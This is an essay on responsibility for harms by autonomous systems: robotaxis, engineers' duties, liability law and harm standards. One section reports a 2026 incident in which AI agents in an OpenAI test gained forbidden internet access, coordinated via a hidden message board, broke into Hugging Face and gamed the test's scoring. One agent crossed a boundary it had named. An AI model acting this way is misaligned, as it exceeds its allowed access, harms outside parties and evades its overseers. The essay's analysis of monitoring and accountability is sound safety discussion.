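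Supervision gets harder as machines get faster. Sparrow predicted that air combat would leave people too little time to approve each decision, and that any country whose weapons waited for approval would be at a disadvantage. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, describe a civilian version, in which the head of a research group has an AI secretary that handles dozens of messages an hour. If she approves every reply, she saves no time, and if she only reviews overall patterns, she will notice some harms too late. They propose that she set out beforehand what the secretary may do, what it must respect and when it must refer a decision to her, and that she revise these instructions after inspecting its work. She would then exercise most of her control before the secretary acts, as the designers of a taxi do.

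Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp think that philosophers have been worrying about a gap in responsibility when the gap may be in control. If designers fail to take due care, they are indirectly responsible for what the machine does. If they take due care, the harm is a blameless accident, so no responsibility is missing in either case. The remedy for a lack of control is to redesign the machine or restrict its use. This argument is persuasive about culpability and turns attention to active responsibility, but a blameless accident can still leave the victim without an explanation.

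Daniel Tigard also denies that there is a gap. He argues that our practices of holding one another responsible are flexible enough to cope with new technology, and he emphasises forward-looking responses that correct the behaviour. His view is most helpful for active responsibility. Peter Königs is willing to accept that there may be gaps but questions whether they matter. Surveying the debate in *The Accountability Horizon*, Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026) class him as a "deflationist", someone who thinks existing institutions can absorb whatever uncertainty remains. If an insurer pays the man with the broken leg, and the regulator makes the company fix its software, it is fair to ask what blaming somebody would add. This is a reason to accept the culpability gap, though it doesn't close it. The argument is less convincing about accountability, because Sparrow's grieving relatives want an explanation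 for the death, which compensation doesn't provide.

Trystan Goetze argues that computing professionals are "morally entangled" with the systems they build, so they can bear vicarious responsibility for what a system does even when they are not at fault. A parent whose small child breaks a neighbour's window is in a similar position. She may have done nothing wrong, but she ought to apologise to the neighbour, while a stranger who saw it happen need not.

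Maximilian Kiener has argued that people can also take responsibility voluntarily, much as they take on an obligation by making a promise. Champagne and Tonkens (2015) had earlier suggested, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, that a person could agree in advance to accept responsibility for an autonomous weapon's actions as a condition of holding a prestigious office, even with no other causal link to those actions.

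A volunteer can owe explanations and apologies, so these proposals partly close the gap in moral accountability, and in public accountability too if the volunteer is an official. They can't close the culpability gap, because nobody becomes blameworthy by announcing that he is. They also depend on somebody volunteering, and a company could pay a junior employee to take the blame. Baum, Kiener and their colleagues propose what they call strict moral answerability, which doesn't require a volunteer. The head of the research group owes an answer for what her AI secretary does, whether or not she was at fault, because she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. The same reasoning seems to apply to the taxi company, which had more opportunities than she did. But if nobody can find out what the network learned about vans, the company won't be able to explain the system's decision, and will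 have to answer instead for its own decision to release a network that it couldn't understand.

### What the architecture settles

Two arguments from 2026 address this question through the structure of the systems themselves. Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, argues that language models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers people prefer, cannot be agents governed by norms. According to Sarma, a real agent must be able to treat some boundaries as beyond trade-offs and stop when it is about to cross one. The training method combines accuracy, politeness, safety and everything else into a single score, so the resulting system can trade any of them for the others. Sarma concludes that such a system is an instrument, however sophisticated.

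If that is right, the machine cannot be blamed, but its architecture does not settle which people are responsible. Showing that responsibility falls mainly on the designers who chose the architecture would take a further argument, since designers are not the only people involved. In one of Sarma's examples, lawyers submitted a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented, after asking ChatGPT whether the cases were real. Sarma attributes the error to the people who used the system as though it could testify.

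The claim about architecture is also open to doubt, because training a system to get a high score does not prove that the trained system maximises a score whenever it runs. Evolution selected people for reproductive success, yet many people refuse to trade some things away, whatever they are offered. The argument still gives designers a practical reason for caution. If they can't rely on a model to stop itself, they should build something outside it that can stop it.

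Tibebu and Shemtaga make a more ambitious claim. They offer what they describe as a mathematical proof that in some groups of people and AI agents, no acceptable way of assigning responsibility exists. An acceptable assignment gives each member of the group, human or artificial, a share of the responsibility for each type of outcome, and it has to meet four requirements:

- A member gets a share only if it made a causal contribution.
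- No member's share is larger than the probability with which it could have foreseen that type of outcome.
- At least one member's share is above some minimum.
- The shares add up to 1.

The theorem concerns loops in which people and AI agents influence each other, for example a diagnostic program, a treatment program and a doctor whose notes go back to the first program. For each AI agent in the loop, Tibebu and Shemtaga multiply two numbers between 0 and 1. The first measures how far the agent acts outside human approval, and the second how far its beliefs are independent of its supervisor's. The smallest of these products is *a*. They argue that nobody in the loop can foresee the loop's joint outcome with a probability above 1 − *a*. Each member's share of responsibility can therefore be at most 1 − *a*, and the shares of *n* members can add up to at most *n*(1 − *a*). An acceptable assignment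 needs the shares to add up to 1, so none exists when *a* is greater than 1 − 1/*n*. In a loop of three, this threshold is about 0.667. If *a* is 0.7, the three shares add up to at most 0.9, which leaves at least a tenth of the responsibility unassigned.

As first described, none of the paper's three worked examples crosses the threshold. The hospital scores 0.175, the group of trading programs scores 0.621, and the government office has no loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga have to raise the trading programs' autonomy to get a case above the threshold. They also ran 3,000 simulated groups, but acknowledge that these test only whether the model is internally consistent.

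Several of the theorem's assumptions are unrealistic. The proof needs an outcome that only members of the loop can causally affect. This excludes the people who designed the AI agents, who in real life have an enormous effect on what the agents do. So even if the theorem is correct, it doesn't show that designers escape responsibility.

The cap that foresight places on each person's share of responsibility is also odd. Suppose a drunk driver has a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing someone on his way home, and he does kill someone. If nobody else could foresee the death any better, his share of the responsibility can be no more than 0.001, and everyone's shares add up to far less than 1. Responsibility would then be impossible to assign in an ordinary case without AI. Tibebu and Shemtaga avoid this result below their threshold only by assuming that the members' foresight adds up to at least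 1.

The proof also seems to have a gap where it goes from the claim that members have little information about what the AI agents will do to the claim that they can't assign a high probability to the outcome. Someone who knows nothing about tomorrow's weather in Bergen can still be nearly certain that it will rain there this year, just as the lift manufacturer can be nearly certain that somebody will be stranded.

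Tibebu and Shemtaga acknowledge other limits. Their model assumes that feedback settles into an equilibrium, so it does not cover groups whose members keep escalating each other's behavior. They also say that the impossibility disappears if it is enough that the group as a whole caused the outcome. They claim that transparency cannot solve the problem at a fixed level of autonomy, but they count any gain in transparency as a reduction in autonomy, so transparency can help in practice.

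### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 the AI company OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit security flaws in software. The models were running as agents, able to carry out long series of actions on a computer. They were supposed to have no internet access, and most were supposed to work alone. Instead they got onto the internet, exchanged messages and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to do this. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to attempts to cheat on the test by finding solutions elsewhere.

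Matthias's argument seems to fit the case well. The agents exploited previously unknown flaws and organised themselves in ways that surprised even specialists. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, an outside investigator called the incident "absolutely wild".

But the kind of behaviour was easier to foresee than the details. Developers have long known about reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward in a way nobody intended. OpenAI's own example is a game-playing agent from about a decade ago that kept collecting the same targets instead of finishing a boat race. In July the company was testing very persistent agents on breaking into software. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which none of the company's models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident.

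OpenAI also had specific warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and noticed forbidden internet access. In early July the agents' activity took down an internal service. The security team rebuilt the service, which wiped the message board, but the leaders of the response did not know that the board existed or understand what the messages meant. The tests resumed, and the agents soon had a new board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such signs and failed to act on them. These warnings matter more for blame than the general history of reward hacking, because someone at OpenAI had already seen agents doing two of the things that made the attack possible.

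OpenAI also had precautions that it did not apply to these tests. It protects its public products with safety classifiers and other controls, and it was already monitoring the written reasoning of many of its models for signs of trouble. It had a reason to relax some of these measures, since it wanted to find out what the models could do, but a monitor that only raised an alarm need not have spoiled the measurement. OpenAI later found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold under the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. It also says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, but it had improved that monitoring with hindsight from the incident, so an earlier version might have done worse.

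The company accepted a good deal of fault. It wrote that the incident "should never have occurred", that it should have responded sooner to some early signals, and that weaknesses in how it escalated warnings had contributed. It describes these mostly as failures of process, but they amount to a fairly strong case that the company was negligent, and perhaps reckless if anyone who understood the May warnings allowed the tests to go on. It is harder to say how much of the blame belongs to particular people, since those who had seen the message board were apparently not those who handled the July response.

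The agents' recorded reasoning doesn't help OpenAI's defence, though some of it might seem a reason to blame the agents instead. One agent noted that attacking Hugging Face was arguably unauthorised and then carried on, while others declined to take part. Sarma thinks such text only imitates a commitment to norms. Whether or not that is right, an agent that can describe a boundary and then cross it is a good reason to keep a monitor running.

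The culpability gap is therefore small here, at least for the company as a whole. The active responsibility gap was larger, because the people who could stop the tests lacked the information they needed to know they should. OpenAI has since set clearer rules for who can stop a run and who must approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, it now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

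Accountability to outsiders is still incomplete. OpenAI invited METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, to examine the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report working at OpenAI's premises for six days in total. Greenblatt's summary for Redwood, published under the same title (2026), says that the agents found a universal way of cheating on the test within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept it. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. The first message on the improvised board dates from 12 May, before that period.

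The earlier period matters because the behaviour may have begun in training. OpenAI says that complicated forms of cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that training then reinforced them. If so, behaviour that nobody foresaw in July came partly from what the company had rewarded in the spring. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to be able to trace misbehaviour back to particular training runs and check whether a developer's planned remedies would deal with the cause. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

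## How responsibility is divided among engineers, companies, operators and users

It is hard to say which of OpenAI's employees should have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this kind of difficulty the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He was writing about governments, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is difficult to hold any one of them morally responsible for it.

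The taxi company has the same problem. One engineer set the braking threshold, another chose the training data, a manager picked the streets, and a director set the launch date. The man might not have been hurt if any one of them had chosen differently.

In *Designing Responsibility* (2017), Thompson explains why it is a mistake to blame only individuals or only the organisation. Blaming only individuals can punish people who could not have prevented the harm, or let a chief executive "take responsibility" and carry on as before. Blaming only the organisation treats everyone in it alike, including any employee who tried to report the problem. Thompson does not object to courts fining organisations, but thinks individuals are responsible more often than they admit, because their usual excuses are weak.

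Thompson rejects the excuse that somebody else would have done the same thing, because if it excused one person it would excuse all the others too, and nobody would be responsible. He therefore counts an act as a cause if, with no one else ready to do the same, the outcome would not have happened without it. By this test, an engineer's choice of threshold can be a cause of the outcome even if a colleague would have set the same one.

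Executives often plead ignorance, but Thompson holds them responsible for a subordinate's mistake if they should have known that such mistakes were likely, even if they couldn't have foreseen that particular one. Mistakes are likely, for example, when staff have strong incentives to finish quickly. Officials who claim they had no choice usually mean that they disliked their options, like Aristotle's sea captain, who must throw his cargo overboard or lose the ship. They are still responsible for the option they chose.

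Thompson rejects all these excuses, but he still thinks the individual faults can add up to much less than the harm. He proposes appointing people to look for flaws in how the organisation works and get them corrected, so that everyone will know whom to blame if they don't. These overseers need to be independent and well informed, which is difficult because the people who know an organisation best usually work there. OpenAI's new rules about who can stop a test go some way towards providing such oversight, but its employees have little independence from it.

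### Nissenbaum's four barriers

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied Thompson's problem to computing in 1996 and added three more barriers to accountability. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), a group that includes Nissenbaum, have since revisited all four:

- Many hands: many people contribute to a system, so it is hard to blame any of them for what it does.
- Bugs: developers shrug off responsibility by treating errors in software as unavoidable.
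- The computer as scapegoat: people blame the machine as if it were a moral agent.
- Ownership without liability: companies own their software and profit from it but avoid responsibility for the harm it does.

The excuse about bugs is partly true, since every large program contains errors. But a company that expects errors can plan for them, just as the lift manufacturer could plan for stranded passengers. On ownership without liability, Grodzinsky and colleagues note that most software developers disclaim all warranties, even when customers use the software exactly as intended.

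### A chain of four parties

The second of The Rules responds to the problem of many hands. It describes shared responsibility as "not a zero-sum game". Under this rule, no one's responsibility shrinks "simply because more people become involved", and each person must answer for the artefact's effects as far as he or she could reasonably foresee them.

Suppose the taxi company had bought its cars instead of developing them. A model maker trained the vision software and found in tests that it was slow to recognise people half hidden by vans. The model maker warned the car manufacturer, which did not change the braking threshold. The taxi company had records of near misses beside parked vans but kept using the same streets. The passenger did not know about the test results or the near misses.

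Under the second rule, the manufacturer and the taxi company are each responsible for carrying on when they could foresee the injury, and neither can use the other as an excuse. The passenger could foresee almost nothing, so she bears almost no responsibility. This seems right, because when two men push a stranger off a bridge, each is more than half to blame. If responsibility were instead a fixed total to be divided, each company could reduce its share by bringing in another supplier.

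How much responsibility the model maker bears depends on the word "simply" in the rule. The model maker is less responsible than the manufacturer because it clearly warned a company that could act on the warning. If it had buried the warning in an appendix, the manufacturer's involvement would do little to excuse it.

Tibebu and Shemtaga's proof that responsibility is sometimes impossible to assign requires everyone's shares of responsibility to add up to 1. Anyone who accepts the second rule has no reason to agree to that requirement.

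However, the rule does not specify who should do what or how to divide the hospital bill. All three companies could accept full responsibility for the car while each assumes that another has tested it at night. The bill, unlike responsibility, is a fixed sum, so if the manufacturer pays more, the taxi company pays less. Companies that argue over their share of the blame are often arguing about how much of the bill each should pay.

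### What an individual engineer owes

The best-known case about an engineer's duties inside a large company is the Ford Pinto, a small car that went on sale in 1970. Its fuel tank was behind the rear axle, where a rear-end collision could rupture it, and Ford's own crash tests at about 21 mph had punctured prototypes' tanks. The car still met the safety standards of its time. Several people burned to death in Pintos. In 1980 an Indiana jury acquitted Ford of reckless homicide over the deaths of three teenagers.

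Ford's critics often cite a company memo that weighed an $11 modification against the deaths it would prevent, valued at $200,000 each. The legal scholar Gary Schwartz pointed out in 1991 that the memo concerned rollover fires in American cars generally, and that Ford had prepared it for the regulator. The memo is therefore weak evidence of how Ford decided where to put the Pinto's fuel tank. The crash tests are better evidence that people at Ford knew of the danger.

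The philosopher Richard De George asked in 1981 what Ford's engineers should have done. He thought engineers must at least meet the safety standards of the time, and that customers are entitled to know how safe a car is. But he did not think engineers should generally have to challenge their managers' decisions, especially when doing so could end their careers. He thought regulators were mainly responsible for correcting such problems.

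De George did think that engineers may sometimes go public. The teaching page *DeGeorge's Conditions* quotes his three conditions for this:

1. The product will do serious and considerable harm.
2. The engineers have told their superiors about their concerns.
3. If their immediate superiors did nothing, they have tried every channel inside the company, up to the board of directors.

The engineer has a duty to go public only if she also has documents that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that she is right, and strong evidence that going public will prevent the harm.

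Borenstein, Herkert and Miller (2017), in *Self-Driving Cars*, reply that this asks too little. The Pinto's engineers had met the standards of their day, and people still died. Standards for self-driving cars were developing more slowly than the cars themselves, and a company that waits for regulators or lawsuits will usually act only after someone has been hurt. Borenstein and colleagues also note that the Pinto's known fault was in one component, whereas a self-driving car is a whole system, with an estimated 100 million lines of code, that must cope with unpredictable people.

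They propose that every company should show, through monitored trials on test tracks, that its cars will not make the roads less safe. They compare this to the trials drug companies must run. Engineers would share responsibility for these trials with managers and regulators, and should insist on them even under pressure from their employers. Borenstein and colleagues wanted highly automated cars kept off public roads until they had been tested more thoroughly. Companies have since put such cars into commercial service, so the question for many engineers is now what to do about a fleet already carrying passengers.

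De George's demand for documents works particularly badly for machine learning. Suppose that an engineer at the taxi company suspects that the cars brake too late beside vans. To prove it, she needs the results of tests that the company has decided not to run. On De George's view, the less the company tests, the weaker her duty to speak. That can't be right, because a company that refuses to test is more worrying than one that tests and finds a fault.

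There is still something to be said for De George's caution. Engineers disagree about risks, and one who goes to the newspapers with a mistaken suspicion may ruin her career and delay a car that would have saved lives. But she has other options before that. She can put her objection in writing, ask for the missing tests and refuse to sign the release. If she owes the public all of that, De George's conditions for taking the last step seem less lenient. (Engineering codes already tell her to put public safety first, but Borenstein and colleagues find it unclear how to apply this to particular cases.)

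### When the nearest person takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that human operators can take the blame for machine failures they had little power to prevent, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. She compared these operators to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside.

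One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The operators thought a valve had closed because a light on their control panel had gone out, but this meant only that the control system had sent the command to close it. Early accounts emphasised the operators' errors, but the operators had been misled by a panel that somebody else had designed.

The Uber crash in Tempe is a harder case. The operator had been looking at her phone, and the National Transportation Safety Board named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor safety procedures and poor supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. In 2019, prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

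The safety driver was at fault, and she could probably have prevented the death if she had been watching, so she isn't a pure example of a moral crumple zone. But people find it very hard to keep watching a machine that almost never needs them, and Uber gave that job to one person. The software sounded an alert only about 0.2 seconds before the impact. Under the second of The Rules, her fault does not reduce the fault of the people who gave her the job.

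Most of the AI developers interviewed for *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues, 2019) had tried to reduce the harm their systems might do, but thought it was ultimately up to users to stay safe. The study interviewed six people at five companies that were developing AI for uses including healthcare, industry and vehicles. All six said that considering ethics was useful but that their development practices did not take it into account. They mostly described responsibility in terms of money, customers and the law.

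Several of the developers interviewed also thought that users had no need to understand how the systems worked, and one said this of paper-mill workers who received his system's suggestions. It is hardly fair to expect users to catch a system's mistakes if nobody has told them enough to recognise one. The developer of medical software felt more directly responsible for the people it affected, and the one at the vehicle company aimed to build a system that did less harm than humans in the same situation. Six interviews from 2019 can't show what the industry as a whole believed then or what developers think now.

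A more recent experiment, *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), examined the question from the operator's side. It analysed results from 274 people recruited online, who watched ten short videos of a delivery drone getting into trouble. In each, the participant had seven seconds to choose a remedy or reject all those on offer. The screen always showed six actions, but a simulated AI system greyed out the ones it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on the group. In the last video the drone crashed whatever the participant chose. Participants then rated how far they agreed that they, the system and its developer were each responsible for the crash.

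People with only one available action felt less responsible than people in the other three groups, whose ratings did not differ significantly from one another. The one-action group also made better decisions in the earlier videos, as expected, since the only button they could press was the right one. Their ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ from those of the other groups. Faas and colleagues report no change in ratings of the AI system's responsibility in their abstract, but a significant difference between one action and six in their results.

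In the last video, nobody in any group could have saved the drone, yet people who had several useless options felt more responsible than people who had one. A company could therefore make its operators feel responsible without giving them any real control. Faas and colleagues warn designers against offering such "pseudo-choices". It is also troubling that when the operators felt less responsible, they did not hold the developer more responsible.

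The study measured how responsible participants felt, and people can feel responsible when they are not. Nothing real was at stake, and the participants were not trained drone operators, who might have noticed sooner that their role was mainly to press a button.

### How the law chooses who answers

Recent laws on self-driving cars and software assign liability without settling who is to blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people often confuse responsibility with liability.

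Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 divides responsibility among companies, operators and users. Every self-driving car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", which takes legal responsibility for how the car drives itself. This will usually be the manufacturer or the software developer, and it must be of good repute and in good financial standing. The person in the driving seat becomes the "user-in-charge", and prosecutors generally cannot charge her with an offence arising from how the car drives while the self-driving feature is on. She remains responsible for other things, such as insurance. When a car has no user-in-charge, as with a driverless taxi, a licensed operator takes on duties towards it.

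If such a car runs a red light, the regulator can fine the entity, order it to make changes or suspend the car's authorisation, without first finding an engineer to blame. Fault matters more in another part of the Act, which makes it a crime to withhold information about a car's safety or to give false information about it. The penalties are heavier if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. An earlier law, from 2018, makes the insurer pay the victim first, then lets it recover the money from whoever was legally responsible.

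The Act removes much of the moral crumple zone, because nobody can prosecute a user for failing to watch a car that was supposed to be driving itself. But the user loses this immunity if the car signals her to take over and she has not done so when the warning period ends. Whether that is fair depends on the length of the warning. Ten seconds may be enough for someone looking out of the window but too little for someone asleep. In 2025 the government said it aimed to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

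The European Union's Product Liability Directive 2024/2853 covers compensation for damage caused by defective products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules. Member states have until the same date to write the directive into national law. Liability is strict, so an injured person has to show only that the product was defective and caused the damage.

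The directive counts software as a product, except for free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. It deals with several of the problems that have come up in the taxi case:

- When a court decides whether a product is defective, it must consider the effect of the product's ability to go on learning after its release.
- A manufacturer that still controls a product's updates can be liable for a defect that appears later.
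- If technical complexity makes the case excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume a defect or a causal link, as long as the victim shows that it is likely.
- If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the whole amount from any of them.
- Companies cannot use a contract to exclude their liability to the victim.

The ban on contractual exclusions removes much of Nissenbaum's fourth barrier for the kinds of damage the directive covers. The rule on several companies is a practical response to the problem of many hands, because the man with the broken leg can claim the full amount from the car manufacturer, which can then argue with the model maker about who should bear the cost.

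Manufacturers have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time, although member states can restrict it. This defence is narrower than Matthias's argument about learning machines. If someone could have discovered the defect with that knowledge, a company can't use the defence merely because its own engineers did not predict what the car would learn about vans.

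### Sharing the cost among users

Both laws place most of the burden on companies. The philosophers Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin argued in *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2015) that users should share it. They worried that full liability might discourage manufacturers from developing cars that would save many lives.

One option is to give users of self-driving cars a duty to watch the road and intervene. This is reasonable as long as a person can predict and prevent accidents better than the car can. Once the car drives itself completely, it is unreasonable to expect users to stay alert for hours and react in time. The duty would also prevent blind people, who are among those who would benefit most, from using the cars.

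Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin suggested that users are responsible for taking part in a risky practice. Everyone who uses a self-driving car helps to create a risk to other people, and whose car hits someone is largely a matter of luck. Making that one user pay for everything would be unfair, so all users should share the cost through a tax or compulsory insurance.

This works well as a way to pay for blameless accidents, but it is less convincing as an account of who is responsible, at least for taxis. The passenger in the driverless taxi took no more risk with other people's safety than a passenger in an ordinary taxi. Nobody thinks ordinary taxi passengers are responsible for their drivers' accidents, even though their fares help pay for the insurance.

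The scheme could also weaken the incentive to build safer cars. If every ride carried the same charge, passengers would pay no more of it to ride with a company that skipped its night-time tests than with one that ran them. An insurer could correct this by charging each company according to its injury record. Careless companies would then have to raise fares or accept lower profits.

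## The argument that a replacement must do no more harm than what it replaces

An insurer that charges each taxi company according to its injury record still has to decide which records are good enough. The no-more-harm standard is one way to decide. The standard needs an argument, even though it may sound obvious, because the reasons for it affect what the taxi company has to count.

### From imposed risk to a standard

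One can assemble an argument for the no-more-harm standard from writing on medical ethics and on the ethics of risk:

1. Replacing a person or an older technology is a choice.
2. Many of the people whom the replacement puts at risk did not choose it.
3. Anyone who knowingly raises the risk to other people needs a justification that those people could accept.
4. So a replacement that does more harm than what it replaces is wrong, unless something outweighs the extra harm.

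Many people think it is worse to cause harm than to allow it, so it matters that replacing something is a choice. Hutler, Rieder and colleagues (2023) apply this idea to medical robots in *Designing robots that do no harm*. They argue that non-maleficence, a doctor's duty to avoid directly causing harm, is the minimum that patients can expect of a robot that takes over medical tasks. A taxi company that puts driverless cars on the street also acts, so it can't describe the injuries they cause as harm it merely failed to prevent. The European Union's (2013) common rules for how railways evaluate risk also give change a special status. They call for an evaluation whenever new material or a change in operating conditions imposes new risks.

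The man behind the van had no say in the risk, unlike the passenger who chose to ride in the taxi. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) describes the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's distinction between the people who run a risk, the people who benefit from it and the people who decide on it. Hansson asks whether those who run the risk share in the benefit, and whether those who decide gain from exposing others. The taxi company decides and profits, its passengers benefit, and the man behind the van may get nothing. He didn't choose to live among human drivers either, but under this argument a replacement is objectionable only if it makes his situation worse.

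The need for a justification is harder to make precise. Many philosophers accept that people have a right not to be put at risk, as well as a right not to be harmed, but Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, notes that spelling out this right leads to notorious puzzles. The right can't be absolute because, as Hansson writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on risk, nobody could then drive a car in a town where anyone else lived. Ignoring risks below some probability doesn't obviously help. Robert Nozick pointed out in 1974 that if stealing a penny violates someone's rights, it is hard to say why a small chance of a serious injury doesn't.

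Hansson suggests that each person has a right not to be put at risk by others, but that other considerations can override this right. Exposing someone to a risk can be acceptable if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. For example, I may drive near you because you may drive near me.

The no-more-harm standard seems attractive because it can be applied without settling exactly how much risk drivers may impose on pedestrians. Nobody has worked that out, but most societies accept roughly the amount they have. If a driverless taxi leaves everyone's risk unchanged, the company can rely on whatever justified the risk before. If the taxi raises somebody's risk, the company must give that person a new justification.

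Under the clause "unless something outweighs the extra harm", the company must at least say what the benefit is and who gets it, though one might object that the clause still leaves room for almost any excuse. A driverless ambulance that hit slightly more pedestrians but reached heart-attack patients five minutes sooner might be acceptable, since any pedestrian could have a heart attack one day. A company whose driverless taxis hit more pedestrians but saved it money would have a much weaker case.

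### A railway rule and a German commission

Engineers used a version of the standard long before driverless taxis existed. French railways have a rule called GAMAB, short for *globalement au moins aussi bon*, or "globally at least as good". It requires the overall risk of a new transport system to be no greater than that of an equivalent existing one. "Globally" means that designers may accept more risk of one kind, such as doors closing on passengers, if they reduce another kind by at least as much.

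The rule, known as GAMAB, is associated with *EN 50126*, a European railway standard that applies to new systems and to new parts of existing ones. According to the catalogue entry from Slovenia's standards body, SIST (2018), the standard sets no safety targets for particular railways and no approval process. Authorities therefore still have to choose a test of acceptable risk, and GAMAB is one of several. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes GAMAB as requiring a new system to be safer than existing ones, but the French phrase it stands for, *globalement au moins aussi bon* ("overall at least as good"), also allows equal safety.

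The best-known version of this argument for cars comes from Germany. In 2016 the transport minister appointed the 14-member Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, chaired by the former constitutional judge Udo di Fabio. Its members included lawyers, philosophers, engineers, a Catholic bishop and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. The commission's 2017 report set out 20 rules. Under the second rule, the authorities may license automated driving only if it promises to reduce harm compared with human driving, "in other words a positive balance of risks". Under the third, risks that technology cannot avoid do not count against automated driving as long as the balance is positive.

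Taken literally, a positive risk balance is a stricter standard than GAMAB, because a car exactly as dangerous as a human driver would not meet it. Not everyone uses the phrase that strictly. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, define it as no less safe than a human driver, and ideally safer. The commission asked how much safer the cars would have to be for society to accept them, but did not answer.

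By 2023 a positive risk balance was attracting more attention than the older criteria, according to *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023), and a new international standard for automated driving was being built partly on the commission's recommendations. But neither GAMAB nor the German rule specifies whether a company should count all the injuries its cars cause, the injuries per mile, or the injuries to each group of people.

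### Total harm, harm per mile and harm to each group

Let *h* be the number of serious injuries per mile with human drivers, and *m* the number per mile with machines. People drive *A* miles before the change, and the machines drive *B* miles after it. If *B* is larger than *A*, the extra miles may replace other travel, such as bus trips, which would have caused *D* injuries. The no-more-harm standard could then mean any of the following:

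- Total harm does not rise: *B* × *m* ≤ *A* × *h* + *D*.
- Harm per unit of activity does not rise: *m* ≤ *h*.
- No group's risk rises: *R*′(*g*) ≤ *R*(*g*) for every group *g*, where *R* and *R*′ are the average risk to a member of that group in a year, before and after the change.

Whether a replacement does more harm can depend on whether harm is counted per mile or in total. Suppose that human drivers in a city cause 100 serious injuries per 100 million miles, and that machines replacing them would cause 65. If cheap rides then doubled the mileage, injuries per mile would fall by 35%, but total injuries would rise by 30%.

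| People injured | Human drivers, 100 million miles | Machines, 100 million miles | Machines, 200 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupants | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| Pedestrians | 30 | 35 | 70 |
| Cyclists | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 65 | 130 |

If the mileage stays the same, total harm and harm per mile both fall by 35 percent, so the machines meet the standard on either measure. They fail it when harm is measured separately for each group, because injuries to pedestrians rise by a sixth. Cyclists are as safe as before, which satisfies a rule of "no more harm" but would not satisfy a rule requiring improvement.

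If the mileage doubles, the machines still meet the standard for harm per mile, but they now cause 130 injuries. Whether total harm has risen depends on what people would have done otherwise. If nobody would have made the extra trips, there are 30 more injuries than before. If all the extra miles replace human driving elsewhere, which would have caused another 100 injuries, the total falls from 200 to 130. Total harm does not rise as long as at least 30 percent of the extra miles replace human driving and the rest are new trips.

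Robotaxis help less when they replace buses. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) point out that cars with human drivers are far more dangerous than mass transit, so robotaxis as safe as those cars could still increase deaths by attracting bus and train passengers. They add that transit might then lose funding. If the extra 100 million miles in the example replaced bus travel that would have injured five people, total injuries would rise from 105 to 130.

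Pedestrians are worse off whether or not the extra miles replace human driving. If all of those miles do, the machines injure 70 pedestrians over the whole 200 million miles, compared with the 60 that human drivers would have injured. If all the extra trips are new, pedestrians suffer 40 more injuries and cyclists 10 more, while the occupants, who get the cheap rides, suffer 20 fewer.

Harm per mile is the easiest of these to measure, and it is what a passenger wants to know when choosing between two taxis. But the risk to a pedestrian or cyclist depends on both how dangerous each car is and how many cars pass. Self-driving cars that are no more dangerous per mile than human drivers could still increase that risk if they doubled the number of miles driven.

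The argument from imposed risk gives the most support to counting harm separately for each group. If a company owes a justification to the people whose risk it raises, telling a pedestrian that passengers are safer does not obviously provide one. Some official bodies also support counting by group. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics*, by Koopman and Widen, cites a 2020 European Commission report that recommends putting no category of road user at greater risk, even if total harm to road users falls. Britain's Law Commission has recommended against shifting risk onto vulnerable groups.

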